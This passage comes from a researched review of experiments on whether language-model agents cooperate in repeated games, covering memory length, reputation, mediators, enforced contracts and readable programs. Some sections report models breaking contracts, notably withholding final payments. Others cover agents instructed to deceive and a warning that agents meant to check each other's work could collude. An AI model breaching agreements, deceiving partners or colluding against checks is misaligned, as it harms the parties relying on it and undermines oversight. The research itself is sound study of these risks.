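Cooperation was an equilibrium in all four games whenever the agents could see at least one round. A trigger strategy can sustain cooperation if the continuation probability is at least 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, 0.25 in the traveler's dilemma, and 0.625 in the trust game. The agents believed this probability was 0.99. A trigger strategy needs only one round of memory, and an agent that sees 80 rounds can ignore 79 of them, so cooperation remains an equilibrium when the window is longer.

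The folk theorem permits cooperation but does not predict it, since mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium. The theory makes a firm prediction only for a window of length 0, where selfish players will defect. Cooperation rates at that length are mostly low, as predicted, with exceptions such as Mistral-7B, which cooperated 82 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma.

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to defections and the retaliation they provoke, which a long window keeps in view for many rounds. In their example from the trust game, Gemma-3-12B with two rounds visible decided in round 3 to try cooperating after a defection, to break the pattern. With 80 rounds visible, it noted in round 256 that its partner consistently defected, and it kept defecting. This was a sensible response to such a partner, but the partner was another copy of Gemma, which could draw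 the same conclusion. People in Ma and colleagues' experiment also recovered more slowly from mutual defection when they could see more of it.

### Replacing the history

A longer history changes both the amount of text and what it contains. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds of the trust game visible but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation.

| Model | 2 real rounds, nothing else | 80 real rounds | 40 invented, 40 real | 78 invented, 2 real |
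|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 11% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 13% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 32% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45% | 2% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 29% | 45% |

Cooperation rose in all five models when only two real rounds remained, so a long prompt alone doesn't prevent it. But besides removing bad news, the invented rounds showed each agent that its partner had cooperated 78 times in a row, which is a good reason to trust it. This is probably why every model cooperated more than it had when it saw two real rounds and nothing else. Neutral text in place of the invented rounds would have been a cleaner test of length.

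In the traveler's dilemma, the researchers also tried invented histories that mixed rounds of mutual cooperation with rounds of the lowest claims. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42 per cent of the time after a purely cooperative history and 3 per cent after a mixed one. Mistral-7B cooperated 52 and 29 per cent of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated fully in both cases.

The experiment also shows how much power an editable record gives its editor. In the trust game, the tempted player gains by defecting against a partner that cooperates. If that player could write the partner's history, it could invent a long run of good conduct, much like the buyer who says, "You promised me a discount."

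### Unequal memories

If long memory makes an agent less cooperative, it should do so even when the partner's memory is short. Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw two rounds of history with a copy that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the shorter history cooperated more in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Gemma-3-12B, for example, cooperated 38 per cent of the time with the short history and 18 per cent with the long one.

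The trust game is poorly suited to measuring the effect of history length because its two players face different temptations. The results list the agent with the short window as player 1 and the agent with the long window as player 2, so some of the gap between them may come from their roles.

The public goods game avoids this problem because all its players have the same payoffs. When one agent with a short window played two with long windows, the difference depended heavily on the model:

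| Model | Agent seeing 2 rounds | Agents seeing 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 64% | 59% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 91% | 90% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues describe distrust as spreading from agents with long memories to the rest of the group. This fits GPT-OSS-20B but not Llama-4-Scout-17B. Llama's mixed groups cooperated about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent when every agent had a short window and 46 per cent when every agent had a long one. The 46 per cent figure varied greatly between runs, so the comparison is uncertain, but it shows no sign that distrust spread.

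### Removing the written reasoning

When the researchers told agents to give only their choice, some of the declines in cooperation disappeared. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7 per cent of the time in the trust game when it reasoned in writing and 100 per cent when it didn't. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate rose from 8 to 85 per cent in the traveler's dilemma when it gave only its choice. Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning lets an agent list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

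These examples are each model's largest effect, and other results don't follow the same pattern. Without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B still fell from 97 to 25 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma between two and 80 visible rounds, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91 to 2 per cent in the trust game. In the public goods game with 80 rounds visible, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53 per cent when it reasoned and nothing when it didn't. So written reasoning can't be the only cause, and it sometimes helps.

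Two results for three visible rounds also look odd. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B contributed to the public good 79 per cent of the time at that length and never at any other, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 61 per cent in the trust game at three rounds but 100 per cent at two and five. Both figures are close to those for agents that did reason, which could mean that some runs were recorded in the wrong column. The comparisons at 80 rounds don't depend on these two figures.

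### Training a model to look ahead

Liu and colleagues also counted words in the agents' reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, forward-looking terms such as "future" and "reputation", as opposed to terms about risk and past patterns, made up 50 per cent of the matched words in the ten stable pairings and 34 per cent in declining ones. As histories grew, words about cooperation became rarer, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common as before. But agents that cooperate have more cooperation to write about, so the counts can't show whether the language caused the behaviour.

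To test this, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game. Another language model had helped select them for being forward-looking, coherent and specific about the history, without regard to the action that followed. With 80 rounds visible, the trained model's cooperation rose in all four games:

| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
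| Public goods | 50% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Trust game | 35% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 17% | 96% |

This training used only the public goods game, and it hardly changed the model's scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. In the traveler's dilemma, claims still collapsed to low values in a minority of runs at some window lengths.

The training may have taught the model simply to cooperate, because 98 per cent of the reasoning that passed the filter for forward-looking language ended in a cooperative choice. It can't have taught the model merely to repeat a label, because the cooperative option had different labels in different games. Training a second copy on cooperative reasoning without the forward-looking language would help show whether that language made a difference.

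It would also help to know how the trained model treats a partner that defects. Liu and colleagues report its results only in games against itself, where an agent that always cooperates does as well as one that would punish a breach. A selfish partner would have no reason to keep a promise to an agent that always cooperates, which would be like a buyer who always trusts.

The other results are also limited because the models played against identical copies of themselves. A model that tends to retaliate faces a partner with the same tendency, so cooperation can break down completely even if the tendency is small. A long history might do less harm with a more forgiving partner. Liu and colleagues also tested only open models, none of them among the strongest now available.

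### Newer models and changing neighbours

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including more recent commercial ones, in repeated games with the full history visible. Most of the games had ten rounds, and the models knew the number of rounds in advance. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

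Even Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model, rarely cooperated after a defection. It cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its opponent had defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 84 and 0.3 per cent. This pattern resembles GPT-4's earlier behaviour, but some of the opponents were programs that always defected, and not cooperating with them was the right response.

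In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperated once it could see at least one past round. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, and 22 per cent after its opponent had defected. The known ending and the different opponents may explain some of this difference. A model's cooperation rate in one game is evidently a poor predictor of what it will do in another.

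A short history can also reduce cooperation when agents can choose their neighbours. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) placed 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents with randomly assigned personality scores on a simulated plane, where they moved around and played a prisoner's dilemma with whoever was nearby. Cooperation was 90 per cent when agents saw no past meetings, 26 per cent when they saw the last meeting with each neighbour, and 8 per cent when they saw the last three.

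Liu and colleagues' agents, by contrast, usually cooperated least when they had no history. Hishiki and colleagues' agents always saw whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, so even those without a history could respond to their neighbours' behaviour. Personality also mattered, since cooperation mostly persisted with longer histories when the agents had no assigned personality scores.

Neither Liu's agents nor Hishiki's could talk to each other. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) reports that messages made one type of agent more forgiving. After both players had defected, messages raised its chance of returning to cooperation from 9 to 22 per cent. Talk may therefore undo some of the harm done by a record of past defections, although, according to renegotiation theory, easy forgiveness also makes a breach more tempting.

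### Remembering whom to ask

So far a longer history has mattered because agents could reward or punish a partner, but a record can also help an agent choose one. Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, gave six agents one passage each and asked them the same question. Two of the passages contained evidence for the answer and four were distractions. Each agent gave a first answer and then had three rounds in which it read one other agent's answer and revised its own.

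A separate program chose whose answer each agent would read. It kept statistics on how well each agent answered after reading each other agent's answers. After 40 questions, the researchers ran another 40, either keeping these statistics or starting again without them.

Keeping them made agents more likely to consult someone else who held evidence. The share of such choices rose by 4.9 percentage points for agents built on Qwen3-32B and 4.1 points for those built on Gemma-4-31B. Random choice would produce about 28 per cent. But Chu and colleagues detected no gain in the accuracy of the final answers. The estimated changes on a 100-point scale were −1.3 points for Qwen and +0.2 for Gemma, both within the margin of error.

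These agents had no reason to mislead each other, so the statistics measured how useful a peer was, not whether it kept its word. The program also learned from the correct answers, which the researchers gave it after every revision. A buyer choosing among sellers would rarely get such reliable feedback, and would benefit from choosing a better seller only if it acted well on what that seller provided.

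## Binding agreements compared with repetition and reputation among language models

Experiments on talk, records and repeated play are hard to compare because they also differ in their models, games and instructions. *CoopEval*, the study by Tewolde and colleagues whose theorem on mediators and contracts was discussed earlier, largely avoids this problem. It tests the same six models in the same four games, first unaided and then under several arrangements meant to support cooperation.

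The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played the four games that Liu and colleagues used to study long histories: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. The prisoner's dilemma is the effort game with 5 subtracted from every payoff. The prompts instructed each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels. The models couldn't send each other messages.

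### How each arrangement worked

Under *repetition*, a model kept the same partner, was shown the last three rounds and was told that another round would follow with probability 0.8. That probability is high enough for a trigger strategy to sustain cooperation in all four games.

Under *reputation*, partners changed at random every round. In the basic version, a model saw what its current partner had done in recent rounds and how those rounds had turned out. The detailed version added, as a nested list, the records of that partner's past partners, of their past partners, and so on.

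For *mediation*, each model proposed a mediator by stating which action the mediator would take for the players who delegated to it, depending on how many delegated. The models then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won. Each player could then delegate to the winning mediator or act for itself.

For *contracts*, the models proposed and voted in the same way, but each proposal attached a payment to each action. In the effort game, a contract might require anyone who chooses low effort to pay the other player 2 points. The winning contract took effect only if every player signed it.

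### What theory says about them

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators and contracts can support full cooperation in subgame perfect equilibrium in each of the games. They prove the same for repetition and detailed reputation if the continuation probability is high enough.

For basic reputation, they prove only that a Nash equilibrium exists. Suppose Susan meets a partner who slacked in his last round. The basic record doesn't show whether he cheated an honest player or was punishing a cheat. If Susan slacks against him in either case, anyone who punishes a cheat will suffer for it later, so the threat of punishment may not be credible. The detailed record lets players use a better rule, in which a player loses good standing only by slacking against someone in good standing.

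The theorem assumes players can see the whole history. When they can see only a few rounds, as in the experiment, the general proof gives only a Nash equilibrium for repetition and for both kinds of reputation. This matters little for repetition in the effort game, where a trigger strategy that looks back one round is subgame perfect. A more serious limit is that universal defection remains an equilibrium under every arrangement.

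### What the models did

The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if all players defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate. The last column gives the average after a calculation in which higher-scoring models become more common.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
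| Detailed reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Basic reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no arrangement in place, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

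The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but the models still have to find it, which is much easier under some arrangements than others. A good contract makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other players do, so a model that has signed one doesn't need to predict their choices. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case, and in the prisoner's dilemma 81 per cent did. The group needs only one good proposal, and in most games at least one won everyone's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The players signed the winning contract even more often.

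Mediation is a little harder for models to use, because they have to recognise that delegating to a well-designed mediator is safe. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. In some of its explanations, GPT-4o correctly identified delegating as the dominant choice but still gave a randomised answer to "stay unpredictable".

For repetition to produce cooperation, a model has to expect its partner to reward cooperation, and one of the models has to cooperate first. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the opening round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, the two games in which repetition performed poorly.

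Reputation is harder still, because the reward has to come from strangers. The models mentioned uncertainty about what others would do in 58 per cent of their explanations under reputation. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner who had just defected. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners with no record yet, so a good record did little to help a player.

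### Did more detail make reputation worse?

In theory, the detailed record should have helped, because it lets agents tell cheats from those who punish them. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way the prompt presented it, hurt more than it helped. They note that people also tend to judge others by simple rules about what they did, without considering whom they did it to.

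There is little evidence that the extra detail in reputations hurt the models in general, and no sign that it helped them. Most of the gap between the two versions comes from the trust game, where basic reputation scored 0.67 and detailed reputation 0.43. Tewolde and colleagues also ran the prisoner's dilemma with five combinations of history length and continuation probability. The basic version did better in three and the detailed version in two.

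In these extra runs, average payoffs under basic reputation with three rounds visible fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.9, on a scale where mutual defection yields 1 and mutual cooperation yields 2. Theory doesn't explain this drop either, since a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Payoffs under repetition hardly changed with the number of visible rounds or the continuation probability.

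### Does binding beat memory?

On average, binding agreements scored higher than repetition, which lets agents remember what others did, but that advantage comes from the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition, mediation and contracts scored about the same. In the trust game, which is the closest to the service game, repetition scored higher than both mediation and contracts. The study's margins are ±0.14 for the repetition average and ±0.08 for the mediation average, so those two are too close to rank with confidence.

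Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt as a check, and the ranking of the mechanisms nearly reversed. Out of a possible 5 points, the models averaged 3.67 without help, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition and at least 4.89 with either kind of reputation. In a stag hunt, nobody is tempted to cheat a partner who cooperates, so a contract has little to fix. Contracts didn't solve the coordination problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, possibly because the payments complicated a simple choice.

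The results also depend on which models are playing. For the last column of the table, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps in which models with above-average scores gained share. The average score rose to 0.99 under repetition and practically to 1 under mediation and contracts. Without an arrangement it fell to 0.02, because the models that still sometimes cooperated lost share. These shifts were calculated from the recorded match-ups, and no model learned anything. They imply that contracts had scored higher mainly because they worked better in a mixed group. Among models that do well with each other, remembering three rounds was enough to reach 0.99. The calculation wasn't possible for reputation, because partners keep changing.

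Contracts did not benefit every model in the mixed group. Payments can move points from one player to another, so a model can lose by signing a contract that raises the total. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. However, Claude's average varied greatly between runs, and Qwen's lead disappeared when the mix of models changed.

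The design also favours binding in ways that a real market would not. The program that ran the games observed every action and enforced every contract perfectly at no cost. The repetition and reputation conditions showed only three past rounds, or two to four in the extra runs, so the study doesn't show how binding compares with a long memory. The researchers ran each match-up only three times and relied on totals across many match-ups.

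Proposing and voting may have helped by themselves, since they let the models show what they wanted. The study can't separate this effect from that of enforcement because it has no condition in which the models voted on a contract that nobody enforced. It also measures only cooperation, not whether models keep their promises. The models made no promises under repetition or reputation, and under a contract they could defect and pay.

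### Contracts with and without enforcement

*Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an early test of enforceable contracts for language-model agents, had GPT-4 agents propose payments that the game's code then carried out. Each contract had a fixed form, and the agents chose only the amount. With contracts, total earnings tripled in a prisoner's dilemma, rose by 40 per cent in a public goods game, and rose by 33 per cent in an apple-picking game where apples grow back faster if players leave some nearby apples unpicked. But in one run of the public goods game, a single agent refused the contract and contributed nothing, and the others soon copied it.

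The agents did worse in the apple game when Yan and colleagues gave them more freedom to choose, for example, whom to contract with and for how many rounds. A larger set of contracts can't lower the best outcome available, so the agents must have chosen badly from it. The study is small, with five runs of each version of the apple game and ten of the simpler games, and it used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

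*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) later compared enforced contracts with unenforced promises directly, using a game in which two agents cross a board of red and blue squares. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour, and each agent starts with chips of mostly one colour. An agent can promise to provide chips for some of its partner's later steps, but nothing enforces the promise. On average across six models, agents failed to provide 32 per cent of the promised chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures were not betrayals, because an agent could have run out of chips.

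Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a separate model turned the conversation into a list of squares and payers, both agents approved the list, and code made the payments. In the other, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the separate model reread the whole conversation at each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the next step. The code-enforced contract raised joint earnings from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

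On boards where each agent needed the other, the form of the contract made a large difference:

| Agreement | Both agents reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Unenforced promises only | 61% |
| Contract in code, plus promises | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language, plus promises | 46% |

Both kinds of contract covered roughly 2.6 squares per game, but the agents needed four between them and had to arrange the rest through unenforced promises. Agents with a contract in ordinary language arranged about half as many of the remaining squares as agents with the other kind, and when they declined a trade they nearly always said the contract already covered them. An incomplete contract can thus do harm if the parties treat it as complete. These figures come from a single run per board for five of the six models, and every model played only against itself.

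Without enforcement, even recent models often break contracts. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol on supply contracts for a catering business. The customer and supplier took turns paying and delivering over eleven weeks. Each model's partner was a program that kept to the contract until the model broke it.

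As suppliers, Claude broke the contract first in 42 per cent of games, GPT-5.6-Sol in 29 per cent and Gemini in 16 per cent. As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 90 per cent, usually by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. This is another case of a known last round, since nothing follows the final payment. GPT-5.6-Sol gained little from these breaches, earning an average of 366 as a customer, compared with 344 for a program that complied. The models did not break fewer contracts when the terms were easier to meet.

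The researchers wrote these contracts, so the models were not breaking their own promises. The researchers also told the models to maximise their earnings. When Sajja and Zimmermann changed the instructions, telling the models not to breach first or that the parties would deal with each other again, breaches fell sharply, to between 3 and 13 per cent of games. The models also earned less, and as suppliers they earned much less than the program that complied. A sentence in the prompt can therefore prevent many of the breaches that a penalty would, but the other party can't see that sentence and the model's owner can delete it.

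### Agents that submit readable programs

A program that the other side can read can secure cooperation without payments, as Tennenholtz's solution to the prisoner's dilemma showed. To use such programs, a model has to understand what its partner's program will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code.

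Agents built on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs and played them against each other. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, or of a game in which players collect coloured coins. The agents then saw the opponent's program and the results, and could rewrite their own program. This happened ten times. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

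The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first of the ten stages, and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. About 90 per cent of the later programs showed some response to the opponent's previous program, so the agents were still adapting, but mostly between stages. The agents had both a readable commitment and a history to use, and they came to rely on the history.

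The programs played ten rounds and could punish a defection within the match, so this does not test binding in a one-shot game. In a one-shot version, they could rely only on the code. The agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. But in a calculation like the one in *CoopEval*, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers always won.

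Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner assume that each side sees the other's exact code. In practice, an agent may know only that its partner runs on a model from the same company. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, the players are back in the ordinary game, where both defect. With exact knowledge, a program can be written to cooperate only when it finds a proof that the other will too, and two such programs cooperate if they are allowed to search for long enough proofs. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma with levels of transparency between these extremes, greater transparency led to more cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues see this as a risk as well as a benefit, because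 agents meant to check each other's work could use the same knowledge to collude.

### What can enforce an agreement between software agents

Outside an experiment, no program sees every move and settles every account. Several existing devices do part of this job:

| Device | What it secures | What it leaves open in the service game |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow: a third party holds money until the agreed conditions are met | The money exists, and neither side can take it alone | Whether the third party judges the work correctly |
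| Signed mandate: an owner's digitally signed permission for an agent to act within set limits | Proof that the owner authorised the deal | Whether the seller does the work, or the buyer has the money |
| Smart contract: a program on a shared ledger that holds funds and pays them out by rule | Payment follows the code, which neither side can change unless the code allows it | Anything the ledger can't observe, including effort, and mistakes in the code |
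| Attested hardware, such as a trusted execution environment | The buyer knows which program they are dealing with | What that program will do when the job arrives |

The last gap is large for a seller built on a language model. An attestation could prove which model and instructions the seller uses, but the buyer would still need to know how often that model slacks under those instructions.

The weak point of escrow and smart contracts is the report of what happened. Suppose the seller posts a bond, the buyer decides first, and an inspector then checks the work. The inspector catches sloppy work 80 per cent of the time but also fails careful work 10 per cent of the time. Slacking gains the seller 0.5 and raises the chance of losing the bond by 70 percentage points, so the bond must exceed 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, to deter it. With a perfect inspector, the threshold would be 0.5. A seller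 who always works hard then loses about 0.07 per sale to the imperfect inspector's mistakes. This loss is small compared with the 1 the seller gains from the trade, but it rises quickly as the inspector gets worse. If the inspector passed careful work only slightly more often than sloppy work, no bond that an honest seller would accept could deter slacking.

A bond or fine also needs someone to pay it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that people often create a language-model agent for one task and then discard it, so penalizing the agent itself achieves nothing. It proposes that the system running the agent enforce limits by stopping the agent automatically when it exceeds its budget. This can keep an agent from overspending, but stopping a seller's agent doesn't produce the careful work that the buyer paid for. To deter slacking, a penalty has to reach the agent's owner, who remains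 after the agent is gone.
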